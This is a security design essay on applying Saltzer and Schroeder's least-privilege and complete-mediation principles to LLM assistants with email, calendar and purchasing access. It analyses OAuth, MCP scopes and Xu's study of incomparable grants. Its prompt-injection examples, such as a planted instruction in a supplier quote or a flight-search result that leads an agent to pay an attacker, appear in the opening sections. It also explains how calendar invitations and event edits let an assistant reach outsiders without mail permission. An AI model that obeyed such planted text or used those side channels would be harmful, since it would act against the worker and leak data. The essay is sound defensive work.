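# Least privilege and complete mediation for LLM assistants that handle email, calendars and purchase orders

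## The assistant, its tools and the 1975 principles

An LLM assistant is a large language model (a program that produces text in response to text) connected to software that carries out the actions its output specifies. With access to an office worker's accounts, it can read mail, arrange meetings and order supplies. Someone has to give it permission to do these things, and deciding how much permission to give is an old problem in computer security. In 1975 Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder of MIT published eight principles for designing systems that protect information, which security researchers still cite. Two of them are least privilege, which means giving each program or user only the privileges its job requires, and complete mediation, which means checking that every access to every object is authorized.

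Suppose an office worker tells an assistant: "Book the supplier review with Ariel next week, email her the agenda, and reorder toner from our usual supplier if it costs under $400." The quoted price is $360, so the order should go ahead. The request would be easy for a human colleague, though it leaves out details such as which document is the agenda, how many cartridges to buy and whether the $400 includes delivery. The assistant has to work these out from whatever it can read.

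### How a sentence becomes an order

Anthropic's *How tool use works* states that "the model never runs anything on its own". The developer gives the model a list of tools, each with a name, a description and a specification of the inputs it accepts. When a task needs one of them, the model produces a tool call, a structured request to run one function of an outside service, such as creating a draft email. OpenAI's *Function calling* guide describes the same arrangement. The application sends the model the prompt and the tool list, receives a tool call, runs the corresponding code, returns the output, and then receives either a final answer or more tool calls.

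The toner request would take at least six calls: look up when both people are free, create the meeting, find the agenda, send it to Ariel, fetch the price, and place the order. Each call is an operation, meaning a kind of action together with its details (order toner for $360 from one supplier). The software that executes the calls is an obvious place for a check, but developers do not always control it. Anthropic runs the code for web search and a few other tools on its own servers, and the developer normally learns of the action only after it has happened.

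Many assistants find and call the tools of outside services through a common standard, the Model Context Protocol (MCP). The assistant's software requests a server's list of tools and then calls one by name. Model Context Protocol (2026), which announced the current version in July, reports close to half a billion downloads a month across the main developer kits. The specification describes tools as "model-controlled", which means that the model can find and invoke them without a person choosing each one. It recommends, but does not require, that a person always be able to deny a call.

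A tool call achieves nothing until the service at the other end accepts it. For that the assistant's software presents an access token, a digital credential that lets its holder use a service within stated limits. A widely used way of issuing tokens is OAuth, which Hardt, Parecki and Lodderstedt (2026), in *The OAuth 2.1 Authorization Framework*, are revising as a draft internet standard. OAuth replaced a worse habit, in which people handed an application their password and with it everything the password opened. For the calendar, the steps run roughly as follows:

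1. The assistant's software asks for access through an authorization server, the system that issues tokens for the calendar service.
2. The worker approves the request.
3. The software receives proof of that approval and exchanges it for an access token.
4. The software presents the token with each request, and the calendar service validates the token and does what the request asks.

The limits on a token take the form of scopes, named permissions such as "read mail". OAuth itself defines no scopes, so each service invents its own, and the assistant can be no more narrowly confined than those names allow. Tokens are short-lived by design, but a service may also issue a refresh token, with which the software obtains new access tokens after the old ones expire. Approval can therefore outlast the afternoon on which the worker wanted toner. The set of permissions an assistant holds at a given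 time is its grant. (OAuth engineers use "authorization grant" more narrowly, for the proof of approval in step 3.)

The worker's typed instruction may not be passed along this chain. The purchasing service receives a valid token and a well-formed order. It can check that the token covers ordering, but it has no record of the $400 ceiling unless someone put one there. Shortening the model's tool list does not restrict the token either. A token that covers sending mail still covers it when the list contains only a tool for drafts. OpenAI suggests offering a model fewer than 20 functions at the start of a turn, but the purpose is to improve accuracy.

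The results of tool calls return to the model as text, alongside the worker's request. This makes prompt injection possible, in which someone places text in material the model reads, such as an email, and the model follows it as if it were an instruction. *LLM Agents Should Employ Security Principles* (Zhang, Su and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a travel assistant whose flight-search tool returns a note with an instruction to authorize a $500 payment to an attacker. In the toner case, the note could be in the supplier's quote. The resulting order would reach the purchasing service with a valid token. The assistant would then be a confused deputy, a program that uses its own authority to serve a party who lacks that authority.

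Zhang and colleagues compare the weakness to the older one of storing code and data in the same memory, which let programs modify themselves or each other. The comparison is helpful up to a point, but assistants need to pick up new instructions as they work, as Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues (2025) observe in *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing*. A tool's description, for example, is outside text, and a model that ignored it could not use the tool. A rule against following any instructions in outside text would therefore disable the assistant.

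### What Saltzer and Schroeder wrote, and for which machines

*The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975) deals with time-sharing computers, which many people used at once from separate terminals. These users shared the machine's storage, but they should not all have had the same authority over its contents. In one example, an airline's reservation agent may make and cancel bookings for passengers whose names he can supply, while a boarding agent may also print the passenger list for his own flights. In 1974, Saltzer had drawn five design principles from his experience with Multics, an early multiuser system, and the 1975 tutorial expanded that work.

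Saltzer and Schroeder offered principles drawn from experience because nobody had a method for building a large system without flaws. Preventing every unauthorized use is a negative requirement, and proving that a system meets it would require showing that its designers had anticipated every threat. Penetration exercises on several general-purpose systems had all succeeded.

Saltzer and Schroeder's protection scheme gives permissions to principals, the people or programs accountable for how those permissions are used. A principal need not correspond to one human being. Someone responsible for valuable information might log in as a different principal for unrelated work, so that an accident during that work could not touch the valuable files. Saltzer and Schroeder present this as an application of least privilege. The same reasoning would give an assistant its own identity, with less authority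 than the worker.

Saltzer and Schroeder warned in 1975 that a user who runs a borrowed program under their own authority is in "real danger", because the program can exercise every power the user has. They concluded that the user must have some faith in whoever supplied it. An employee whose assistant runs on their full account is in much the same position, and strangers can also influence the assistant's behavior by sending an email.

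Most of the paper concerns regions of memory that a program may read or write, but Saltzer and Schroeder also considered other objects. They advised identifying the operations each object supports and defining a permission for each operation. For a queue of messages, they wanted a user to be able to add a message without being able to read other users' messages. An assistant would need the same kind of permission to email Ariel the agenda without being able to read the whole mailbox.

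The table gives the eight principles in the paper's order.

| Principle | What it asks of a design | In the toner request |
|---|---|---|
| Economy of mechanism | Keep it simple and small | An engineer can read, line by line, the code that allows or blocks the order |
| Fail-safe defaults | Start from no access and add permissions | The assistant cannot open payroll files, because nobody gave it permission to |
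| Complete mediation | Check every access to every object | The purchasing service checks a second toner order as it did the first |
| Open design | Do not rely on keeping the design secret | A supplier who knows how the $400 limit works still cannot get past it |
| Separation of privilege | Where feasible, require two keys | The order needs a manager's approval as well as the assistant's request |
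| Least privilege | Give only the privileges the job needs | The assistant can book the review but cannot delete other meetings |
| Least common mechanism | Minimize what users share and all depend on | Two employees' assistants do not share one store of saved notes |
| Psychological acceptability | Make protection easy to use correctly | The worker sees "order toner, up to $400" instead of a list of scope names |

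### The wording of the two main principles

Saltzer and Schroeder wrote that "every program and every user of the system should operate using the least set ..." Their main reason was that a program with few privileges can do little harm when it fails, whether through accident, error or attack. The principle also reduces the ways privileged programs can interact, which makes unintended uses of a privilege less likely. If someone misuses a privilege, investigators have fewer programs to audit. They compared the principle to the military rule of "need-to-know".

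These reasons largely apply to the assistant too. If the assistant misreads "next week" but can create only one meeting, the worker has one wrong meeting to fix. If a planted instruction tells the assistant to forward the company's invoices but the assistant can email only Ariel, the instruction fails even if the model tries to follow it.

Complete mediation means that "every access to every object must be checked for authority." Saltzer and Schroeder called it the primary underpinning of a protection system. They concluded that the checks must also cover unusual operations such as start-up, recovery from a failure, shutdown and maintenance, and that there must be a foolproof way to identify the source of every request. They also advised designers to be skeptical of proposals to save time by remembering the result of an earlier check, since someone may have changed the permissions in between.

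OAuth was designed to make that trade. Hardt and colleagues explain that each service traditionally evaluated its policies on every call, so designers had to either keep the policies synchronized across services or have each service consult a central server every time. Under OAuth, the authorization server evaluates the policies only when it creates a token. If the token itself represents the authorized access, the service then only has to validate it. The service therefore checks the toner order against an earlier decision, and a short token lifetime limits how out of date that decision can be. The MCP maintainers are stricter about tools that return a reference to something stored on the server, such as a shopping basket. They advise the server to verify the caller's authorization on every call and not to treat the reference as proof of it.

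Changing permissions during a job is awkward under any scheme. Saltzer and Schroeder noted that an owner who revokes access to a file in use must choose between letting the user finish and disrupting the user's work. Revoking the assistant's access at the wrong moment could leave the meeting on the calendar but Ariel without an agenda.

Saltzer and Schroeder wrote that their eight principles "serve best as warnings" and did not regard any of them as an absolute rule. Violating one is a symptom of potential trouble, and a system's designers should review the design until they have accounted for the trouble or found it unimportant. So a company that gives its assistant standing permission to read one calendar has not necessarily made a mistake, but it should explain why the extra access is harmless. If the service offers no narrower permission, that explains how the assistant came to have the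 access, but not why the access is harmless.

### How the principles fared

Most of the principles made it into textbooks and the Orange Book, the US Defense Department's standard for secure computers. In *A Contemporary Look at Saltzer and Schroeder's 1975 Design Principles*, Richard Smith (2012) examined which had lasted. Smith judged that five were thriving: least privilege, open design, fail-safe defaults, separation of privilege and least common mechanism. The other three, economy of mechanism, psychological acceptability and complete mediation, had dropped out of central use. Almost all twelve textbooks in the review recognized least privilege, usually under that name, and Smith cited everyday features built on it, such as the Windows prompt that gives a user administrator's rights for a single task.

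Smith called complete mediation "sensible but obsolete". A longer version of the review, *Security Design Principles*, uses email as an example in which no single component makes the whole decision. One device filters network traffic but cannot detect a virus inside a message, other servers check for viruses and spam, and the recipient may verify a signature at the end.

This is evidence about teaching and professional opinion. Smith did not measure how closely deployed systems follow either principle, and engineers can all learn least privilege and still issue broad permissions. The verdict on complete mediation was not unanimous either, since a 2009 textbook by Saltzer and Frans Kaashoek kept it among six security principles. But the reason Smith gave for its decline applies fairly well to the toner request, because the calendar, mail and purchasing services each receive only part of the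 task and none has enough information to evaluate the whole.

LLM assistants have revived interest in the full list of 1975 principles. Zhang and colleagues argue that developers should explicitly apply the established principles, including complete mediation, to assistants. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) extends complete mediation to every step of an assistant's reasoning loop. In 1975 the principals were processes and users and the objects were memory and files, but the architecture applies "unchanged principles" to a new setting.

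Christodorescu and colleagues are less sure that the principles transfer easily to assistants. A phone app is a fixed program with a fixed purpose, so an analyst can read its code to find out which permissions it needs. An assistant has no such program, only a task in ordinary language. In their example, a user asks an assistant to comment on an entry in a project tracker and then, in a follow-up request, to summarize it. The second request needs different permissions from the first, and by then the assistant has already read text from outsiders.

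The caution seems warranted, because the principles depend on conditions that Saltzer and Schroeder could mostly take for granted on a time-sharing machine. Even then the fit was imperfect. They reported in closing that users found the protection mechanisms of the day clumsy and poorly matched to their own picture of the problem. Saltzer and Schroeder did not set out their assumptions as a list. The five below are an interpretation of what the principles need in order to work:

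1. Someone knows what the job is before giving permission for it.
2. It is possible to rank grants, so that "least" picks one out.
3. The system can identify the source of each request.
4. The check has access to the facts that make an action acceptable or not.
5. People can express what they want protected in terms that the system can enforce.

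## What makes one set of permissions smaller than another

To apply least privilege, a designer has to compare grants. This is easy when one grant allows everything another does and more. When each allows something the other does not, the designer needs a further reason to call one smaller, and Saltzer and Schroeder's wording does not supply one.

### Sufficient, minimal and least

Xu (2026), in *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization*, defines the comparison precisely enough to test it on real services. A task T is a set of operations. Each scope allows some set of operations, and a grant F is a set of scopes. The grant's authority footprint, written A(F), contains every operation that at least one of its scopes allows. Then:

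- F is sufficient for T if T ⊆ A(F), meaning that the footprint covers the whole task.
- F is minimal for T if it is sufficient and no other sufficient grant has a footprint strictly inside A(F).

The "least set of privileges" means a sufficient grant whose footprint lies inside that of every other sufficient grant, which is a stronger condition than being minimal. If a service offers a finite number of scopes and some combination of them is sufficient, at least one grant is minimal, but there may be no least grant.

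The definitions compare footprints because comparing permissions by name can give the wrong answer. For example, Google's advertising service AdSense has a full scope and a read-only scope. The full scope allows everything the read-only scope does, so the read-only grant is smaller, even though neither grant contains the other when they are compared by name.

Suppose an invented office service offers four scopes:

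| Scope | See free times | Create meetings | Delete meetings | Send messages | Read mail |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manage calendar | yes | yes | yes | no | no |
| Send mail | no | no | no | yes | no |
| Scheduling | yes | yes | no | yes | yes |
| Full account | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |

To book the supplier review and write to Ariel, the assistant must see free times, create a meeting and send a message. "Full account" is sufficient but not minimal. "Manage calendar" and "Send mail" are sufficient together, but they also let the assistant delete meetings. "Scheduling" is sufficient by itself, but it also lets the assistant read mail. No smaller combination is sufficient, so both grants are minimal, but neither is least because each allows something the other does not. The better choice depends on whether the worker would rather risk a wiped calendar or leaked mail.

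### How often real services offer no least grant

Xu looked for this situation in the tables where Google and Microsoft list, for developers, the permissions each request needs. Google's tables cover 517 programming interfaces and 23,852 methods (a method is one kind of request, such as creating an event). Of the methods that need a scope, 46% list more than one. Any one of them is enough, and Google lets the developer choose. Microsoft's table covers Graph, the interface to its mail, calendar, file and administration services. It links 919 permissions to the endpoints they open (an endpoint is an address that accepts a particular kind of request).

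No public record shows what tasks deployed assistants perform, so Xu generated tasks from the tables. A Google resource task consists of all the methods for one type of resource, provided that type has 2 to 25 methods. A Graph task consists of 2 to 12 endpoints whose addresses begin the same way. A program then listed every minimal grant for every task, without using a language model.

| Source of tasks | Number of tasks | Share with no least grant |
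|---|---|---|
| Graph, software acting for a work account | 493 | 29.8% |
| Graph, software acting in its own name | 450 | 30.7% |
| Graph, software acting for a personal account | 24 | 33.3% |
| Google, resource tasks | 2,822 | 3.2% |
| Google, random sets of 2, 3 or 5 methods | 8,340 of each size | 3.4–4.0% |

Xu attributes Google's lower rate to its finer scopes. The personal-account figure rests on too few tasks to mean much. The other figures describe the tables reliably, but they do not show how often an assistant at work will face such a choice. It could be less often than the figures suggest, because office workers may mostly ask for things that have a least grant. It could also be more often, because each generated task stays within one interface or one area of Graph, while the toner request spans three services. If those services have separate permissions, the whole request has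 a least grant only when every part does.

A third collection of interfaces produced no such cases in 1,500 tasks. Its specifications mostly describe how callers prove their identity, so they contain little about what different permissions allow.

Xu also sorted the pairs of competing grants by what made them incomparable. In 28 to 46% of pairs, each grant reached services that the other did not. In 5 to 13%, one grant reached more operations while the other could change more. The remaining 41 to 67% typically involved a coarse permission over a narrow area and a fine permission over a wide one.

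A vendor could remove any of these conflicts by adding a permission limited to the overlap between the two competing grants. Both grants cover the task, so the overlap would too, and it would be smaller than either. In the invented service, the new permission would cover seeing free times, creating meetings and sending messages. Xu expects this to be most practical for the coarse-against-fine pairs, where the vendor would only need to add an intermediate scope to an existing area.

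### Why a single score does not settle the choice

In one of Xu's examples, two minimal grants let a program read the metadata of a project in BigQuery, Google's service for analyzing large datasets. The `bigquery` scope allows 286 methods across 10 services, including methods that write data. The `cloud-platform.read-only` scope allows 565 methods across 27 services. Someone would choose the first to limit exposure or the second to limit damage. Relying mainly on the type of web request, Xu classes 144 of the first scope's methods and 61 of the second's as changing something. The 61 are odd for a scope with "read-only" in its name, and some may be misclassified.

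Xu compared pairs of competing minimal grants on four measures: how many operations they allow, how many of those change something, how many services they reach, and whether they reach any administrative functions. In 28.7% of 150 Google pairs, one grant was smaller on at least one measure and larger on another. The same was true of 23.4% of 565 Graph pairs for work accounts and 15.7% of 363 Graph pairs for software acting in its own name. Which grant in these pairs counts as smaller depends on one's preferences about risk.

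Microsoft gives almost every Graph permission a privilege level from 1 to 4. Xu scored each grant by its highest level, as some tests of AI agents do, and found that 67.4% of competing minimal pairs in one of the two larger groups and 74.4% in the other had equal scores. For example, two permissions let software list and create records of the access that users have delegated to applications. Both are level 4, but one opens 355 endpoints and the other opens 11.

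The levels also tied 61% of pairs in which one footprint strictly contained the other, where a correct answer exists. The gap in tie rates between these pairs and the competing ones nearly vanished when Xu counted each distinct pair once, so the problem seems to be that four levels are too few for any fine comparison. Google publishes no such scale, but Xu reconstructed a five-level one from FORTIS, a test of agents' tool choices, and it tied between 90.7% and 98.7% of the competing Google pairs.

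Tied grants can allow very different numbers of operations. For example, a program can edit a message in a Microsoft Teams channel under one minimal grant that allows 6 operations or another that allows 265. Across the distinct sets of competing grants, the median ratio between the widest and the narrowest was 2.0 for Google and 3.6 for Graph work accounts. The ratio exceeded ten in 16.7% of the Google sets and 27.5% of the Graph sets.

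### What six frontier models chose

Xu then gave such choices to six frontier models from six vendors. In the first experiment, each model saw a task with all its minimal grants and picked one, for 98 sets of grants. When the models saw only the names of the permissions, they picked the grant with the fewest operations 54.6% of the time. When Xu added the number of operations each grant allowed, the figure rose to 79.9%. The models reacted very differently to these counts. With the counts shown, three models picked the grant with the fewest operations at least 95.9% of the time, while the other three did so between 53.1% and 76.5% of the time.

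The second experiment mixed minimal grants with larger ones for 285 Graph tasks and told the models to choose the grant that added the least authority. Over 1,708 decisions, the models:

- picked a minimal grant 99.0% of the time;
- picked the grant with the fewest operations 74.1% of the time;
- picked a grant that was smallest on all four measures 66.7% of the time;
- picked a grant that another option matched on every measure and beat on at least one 22.1% of the time.

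A test that checked only for minimality would therefore have given these models a nearly perfect score. The models' choices also varied somewhat between runs. Xu repeated some decisions five times with random variation turned on, and a model gave the same answer every time in 73.7% of cases. Two workers who make the same request could therefore get assistants with different permissions.

These results only cover choosing permissions from a list. A deployed assistant usually writes its own request, so it can ask for too little or name a scope that does not exist. The 99.0% therefore does not estimate how often assistants avoid excessive requests in use.

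### Seven ways to narrow a grant

The vendors' tables list kinds of action, or operators, but leave out most of the details that define a specific operation. "Create an order" is one entry whether the assistant can spend $400 or $40,000. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) argues that designers must define least privilege at several levels: the tools the model can see, the need for each call, its arguments, the data that comes back, and the authority that passes to a sub-agent (another model-driven program that takes on part of the job). The table adds time limits, which the paper treats separately, and splits the object of a call from its other arguments.

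| Dimension | A wide grant | A narrow grant for the office worker's request |
|---|---|---|
| Tools visible | Every tool the company has connected | Calendar, mail and ordering tools |
| Operator | Any purchasing action | Place an order |
| Object | Every document | The agenda |
| Argument | Any item, supplier or price | Toner from the usual supplier for under $400 |
| Data returned | Full details of Ariel's meetings | The times when Ariel is free |
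| Duration | Until someone revokes it | Until the order goes through |
| Onward delegation | The assistant may pass on everything it holds | A sub-agent may look up the price but not order |

Limiting a permission in one dimension does not replace limits in the others. In the earlier drafts tool example, hiding a tool from the model left the access token as broad as before. Surapani and colleagues point out that a token with a time limit can outlive the job or expire in the middle of it, so they would also track the state of the job and the number of calls. For example, an hour-long permission to buy toner for under $400 would allow repeat orders unless it were also limited to one use.

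Every added dimension gives grants another way to be incomparable. One grant might allow orders up to $400 for a year, and another orders up to $1,000 for an hour. Neither is smaller, because only the first covers a $50 order next March and only the second covers a $900 order this afternoon. Xu's tables contain no such limits, and Xu reasons that including them could only reveal more incomparable permissions.

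If a company could set all of these dimensions freely, it could build a grant that covered exactly the task, and that grant would be least by definition. The lack of a least grant therefore comes from the limited settings that services offer and does not make the principle incoherent. Even with full control over the settings, the company would still have to work out which operations the task includes.

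Tight limits on each tool may not control what the assistant learns. Surapani and colleagues give the example of a personal assistant that combines calendar, location, email and contact data and infers a relationship that no single source disclosed. They compare this to attacks on statistical databases, in which a series of permitted queries exposes a protected fact. A footprint lists the individual reads but not what can be inferred by combining them.

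### Permission and authority

Saltzer and Schroeder dealt mainly with direct access, in which a program itself reads or changes an object. They acknowledged that there seemed to be no conceptual reason to separate it from indirect access, and called this perhaps the chief defect of their approach. In 2003, Miller and Shapiro's *Paradigm Regained* distinguished permission, which is what a program may do to the objects it can access directly, from authority, which is what it can cause either directly or through other programs acting within the system's rules.

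Miller and Shapiro found it unclear whether least privilege means least permission or least authority, and considered the difference "enormous". In their example, Alice has permission to read a file and Bob does not. If Alice sends Bob copies of the text, Bob has authority to read the file even though his permissions have not changed.

According to Microsoft, software needs only a calendar permission to create an event in Graph, and the server then sends invitations to all the attendees. An assistant without permission to send mail can therefore still email text it has written to anyone it invites, including strangers. Google's *Events* reference describes a similar arrangement, in which the software can choose whether guests receive notifications, but Google warns that some emails might go out even when notifications are turned off. A company that withheld "send mail" to keep information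 from leaving would have left this route open.

A capability is an unforgeable reference that both identifies an object and carries the permission to use it. Miller and Shapiro show their benefit with two ways to copy a file on Unix. The `cp` command receives two file names as text, so it must be able to open any file the user might name. The user's command program can instead open the two files and pass them to `cat`, which then needs access to nothing else, although on ordinary systems `cat` still runs with all the user's authority. A mail tool that accepts any address resembles `cp`. If the company supplies a tool already tied to Ariel's address, the assistant does not need the power to write to anyone else.

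A program can also stand between the assistant and a service. *Robust Composition* (Miller, 2006) describes a "caretaker", a small program that forwards requests to an object until its owner switches it off. Variants forward only certain requests. A company could put one in front of its purchasing service to pass on toner orders under $400 and reject everything else. The assistant would have permission to call this program but not the purchasing service itself.

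An auditor who listed everyone with permission to place orders would then find the forwarder and miss the assistant. Miller observes that a review of permissions alone can fail in this way even when everyone follows good security practice. Here the review would understate the assistant's authority, as in the calendar case, and overstate the forwarder's, because the forwarder's code uses only a little of its full permission to order.

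Ranking grants by authority would be more meaningful than ranking them by permission, but it is harder. Miller explains that nobody can feasibly calculate exactly what a program could eventually bring about, because that depends on how other programs behave. An analyst can calculate a safe upper limit by assuming that every program does everything its permissions allow, but that limit may be so high that the analyst rejects many acceptable arrangements. Accounting for the known behavior of some programs gives a tighter limit that is still safe. Drossopoulou, Noble and colleagues later proposed formal definitions of permission, authority and several such limits in *Permission and Authority Revisited* (2016).

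A sensible analysis of an LLM assistant would assume that the model might make any call its grant allows, because prompt injection could cause it to. The analyst would rely only on the behavior of simpler programs, such as the forwarder that enforces the $400 limit, and would count the invitations the calendar server sends as part of what the assistant can do.

### Choosing without a complete ranking

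Grants can therefore be ranked by footprint only when one footprint contains the other. Otherwise, someone has to decide which risk matters more. But a company can apply least privilege without ranking every pair. It can first discard any grant whose footprint strictly contains that of another sufficient grant. It can then discard any grant that is worse than another on at least one measure the company cares about and better on none, and show the remaining options to whoever approves the request.

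The second step would settle many of the choices between competing grants. Xu's four measures did not conflict for about 71% of the competing Google pairs and 77 to 84% of those in the two larger Graph groups, and at least one measure separated nearly all of them. Ordinary software can make these comparisons from the published tables, and doing so would have prevented the 22.1% of choices in which the models took a grant that was no better than an alternative on any measure and worse on at least one.

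A company may be able to keep permissions to a minimum by granting them one step at a time, as the MCP guidance on acquiring scopes progressively suggests. Xu simulated 23,448 sequences of Google requests in which the software always took the narrowest grant available for the next step. In at least 98.8% of them, the software finished with no more than the minimum permissions needed for the whole sequence. Xu had no comparable data for Graph, where the overlaps are worse.

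The weak point is the choice of measures. Xu's counts give the same weight to deleting a calendar as to renaming a meeting, and they cover permission rather than authority. A grant could be the smallest on all four measures and still be the only one that lets the assistant send invitations to outsiders. A company worried about leaks should add a measure for whether a grant allows such invitations.

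Xu recommends showing the remaining alternatives to the approver, who is accountable for the choice. This may ask too much of a busy office worker. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (2026) cites one vendor's report that users of its coding agent approved 93% of permission prompts. Many of those requests may have deserved approval, so the figure does not prove carelessness. But someone who wants a meeting booked seems unlikely to weigh 286 methods against 565 carefully. Xu also suggests treating the choice as a declared policy, which a company could write in advance. A rule to prefer the grant that allows the least change would select the read-only scope in the BigQuery case before any worker saw a prompt.

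## The permissions that email, calendar and purchasing services offer

A company can narrow its assistant's permissions only as far as its services allow. The table traces the office worker's request through Google's calendar, file and mail services and then a purchasing system. We assume that the agenda is a file in Google Drive and that the supplier emailed the toner quote. The calendar rows use the scopes in Google's setup guide for assistants.

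| Step | Permission strictly needed | Narrowest permission on offer | Excess |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find a time | See when the worker and Ariel are free next week | `calendar.events.freebusy` | Availability on every calendar the worker can see, for any date |
| Create the meeting | Add one event and invite Ariel | `calendar.events` | Reading, changing and deleting other events, and inviting anyone |
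| Get the agenda | Read one document | `drive.file`, if the worker picks the file | Changing or deleting that file |
| Email the agenda | Send one message to Ariel | `gmail.send` | Sending any message to anyone |
| Check the price | Read one message from the supplier | `gmail.readonly` | Reading all other mail and the mail settings |
| Order the toner | Place one order with the usual supplier for under $400 | Varies by system; often, creating orders for one part of the company | Other items and suppliers, and larger amounts unless a separate rule stops them |

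Most of these permissions cover the right kind of action, and nearly all the excess comes from not restricting whose mail, which event or how much money is involved. The `drive.file` scope is narrower because it covers only files that the worker has opened or created with the application. The worker identifies the agenda file and gives access to it in one step by picking it, as in the earlier `cat` example. If the assistant has to search for the agenda itself, it needs something like `drive.readonly`, which covers every file the worker can open.

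### Gmail

Google lists 14 scopes for Gmail. These six matter most for an assistant:

| Scope | Read mail | Manage drafts | Send mail | Delete mail outright |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `gmail.metadata` | Headers and labels only | no | no | no |
| `gmail.readonly` | yes | no | no | no |
| `gmail.send` | no | no | yes | no |
| `gmail.compose` | Drafts only | yes | yes | no |
| `gmail.modify` | yes | yes | yes | no, only to the trash |
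| `mail.google.com` | yes | yes | yes | yes |

None of Gmail's 14 permissions lets software manage drafts without also letting it send. A company that wants a worker to check every message might have the assistant write a draft and the worker press "send", but the token that lets the assistant's software create the draft also lets it send the draft without the worker. The company could instead have the assistant show its text in the chat window for the worker to paste into an email, which requires no mail permission. It could also put a program like Miller's caretaker between the assistant and Gmail to accept only requests to create drafts.

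No Gmail scope limits reading to one sender, thread, label or date, so the assistant needs access to the whole mailbox to read the supplier's quote. The `gmail.metadata` scope excludes message bodies but still covers the headers of every message, which show who wrote to the worker and about what.

The closest option to a narrower reading permission is a group of scopes for add-ons, small programs that run inside Gmail. These scopes work only while the worker is using the add-on, so an assistant that works in the background could not use them. They would suit an assistant that the worker opens beside the supplier's message to ask about the price.

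Google sorts the scopes into non-sensitive, sensitive and restricted, and reviews applications more strictly at each level. An application that stores or transmits restricted data through servers must also pass a security assessment. This gives developers a reason to request `gmail.send`, which is only sensitive, instead of `gmail.compose`, which is restricted. Read-only access and `gmail.modify` are both restricted, so the assessment is no reason to prefer one over the other, although Nylas, a company that sells software for connecting to email accounts, cites its cost as a reason to request read-only access.

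### Mail in Microsoft 365

Nylas matches `gmail.modify` with `Mail.ReadWrite`, a permission in Microsoft Graph, but only `gmail.modify` allows sending. Microsoft requires a separate permission, `Mail.Send`, for that. With only `Mail.ReadWrite`, an assistant can prepare drafts that only the worker can send, but it can also read, change and delete the rest of the worker's mail. Gmail's `gmail.compose` keeps the assistant out of the inbox but lets it send mail. Neither Google nor Microsoft offers a permission that allows only writing drafts.

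Microsoft also distinguishes permissions by whose access the software uses. Longo, Verna and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Permissions*, a study of apps that connect to Microsoft 365, explain three types:

- A delegated permission lets an application act for a signed-in user, within what that user can access.
- An application permission lets it act without any signed-in user, often across the whole organization, and typically needs an administrator's consent.
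- A resource-specific permission covers one team or chat in Microsoft Teams.

Permission names usually consist of a resource, an operation and sometimes a constraint. For example, `User.Read` covers the profile of the signed-in user and `User.Read.All` covers everyone's. The constraint sets how much of the organization the permission reaches. It cannot limit access by sender, recipient or subject, so a delegated `Mail.Read` grants more access than the toner request needs, just as `gmail.readonly` does.

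Application permissions matter for assistants that run overnight or serve a whole department. An assistant with an unrestricted `Mail.Read` application permission could open every mailbox in the company. Microsoft's *Role Based Access Control for Applications in Exchange Online* describes how an administrator can prevent this in Microsoft's hosted mail service by pairing the permission with a list or rule that specifies the mailboxes it covers. These limits apply to email, contacts and calendars. When it announced the feature, Microsoft acknowledged that organization-wide access "leads to over-privileged applications".

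Limiting an assistant to certain mailboxes works only if the administrator also withholds the unrestricted permission. Microsoft keeps the mailbox-limited permissions separate from those that administrators assign in Entra ID, its identity system. Relativity's *Role-based access control*, a help page from a maker of software for legal document review, warns that a token carries every permission assigned to the application in Entra ID, whatever the mailbox limits. An administrator who leaves the broad permission in place could limit an assistant to one mailbox, see that limit listed in the settings, and still have an assistant that can read the chief executive's mail.

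A company that can confine software to one mailbox can also indirectly confine it to one conversation, by giving the assistant its own mailbox and having the worker forward the supplier's quote to it. The assistant would then read only what people sent it, though that could include mail from strangers if its address accepted outside mail. Saltzer and Schroeder's advice to use a separate principal for separate work supports this arrangement. However, the worker would have to find the quote, which is part of the work the assistant was meant to do.

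### Calendars and invitations

Google's *Configure the Calendar MCP server* gives four scopes for developers to add, one each for listing the worker's calendars, checking availability, reading events and writing events.

Availability, or free/busy access, shows when someone is occupied but not why. The assistant can find an hour for the supplier review without learning that Ariel has a job interview or a doctor's appointment. Free/busy access also protects the assistant from prompt injection through calendar events. Anyone who can send the worker an invitation may be able to put text on the worker's calendar, and Google warns that events from unverified sources might contain hidden instructions. With free/busy access, the assistant receives only the busy times and never reads that text.

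Both benefits disappear when the same token carries `calendar.events`, which covers reading events as well as changing them. Since the assistant also has to create the meeting, using a single token for the whole request makes the free/busy scope redundant. A company could instead give the assistant a token for free/busy access only, and give the `calendar.events` token to a small scheduling program that accepts only a time and Ariel's name from the assistant.

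Besides sending the invitations discussed earlier, an assistant with permission to change events can send text to outsiders by editing existing events. If the worker has an upcoming meeting with two customers, an assistant with `calendar.events` could edit its description, and the customers would see the new text without the assistant having to invite anyone. Deleting the meeting could send them a cancellation. For a company worried about leaks or embarrassment, the assistant's authority therefore includes reaching people already on guest lists.

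### Google's MCP servers

On November 24, Google announced in *Simplifying agent access while keeping organizations in control* (2026) that its MCP servers for Gmail, Drive, Docs, Sheets, Slides, Calendar, Chat and Tasks were generally available. An assistant that connects to one of these servers gets a ready-made set of tools and acts with the worker's access to the data.

By late November, Google's *Configure the Gmail MCP server* listed 30 tools. They search and read mail, manage drafts, apply labels, move messages to the trash or spam, and send, reply to and forward messages. One creates filters, which keep sorting incoming mail after the assistant's task ends. The Calendar server has nine tools, which list calendars, find and read events, suggest times, respond to invitations, and create, update or delete events.

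For Gmail, the guide's setup includes `gmail.readonly`, `gmail.compose` and `gmail.modify`, plus a settings scope if the assistant will create filters. According to Google's descriptions, `gmail.modify` already covers reading, drafting and sending, so the other two add little. A developer who follows the guide gives the assistant access to nearly the whole mailbox, even if it only needs to email Ariel. Google lets developers choose fewer scopes in the manual setup, and each tool call works only if the token has a scope that covers it. With `gmail.readonly` alone, the assistant could still see a tool for sending mail, but its calls to that tool would fail.

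The opposite mismatch, in which an assistant has few tools but its token grants broad permissions, is harder to notice. Shortly before the general release, Google's combined setup guide gave creating drafts as the example of what an assistant could do in Gmail. But the setup called for the `gmail.compose` permission, which also covers sending, so the software holding the token could have sent mail by calling the Gmail API directly. An assistant that can run code might do the same if its code can access the token.

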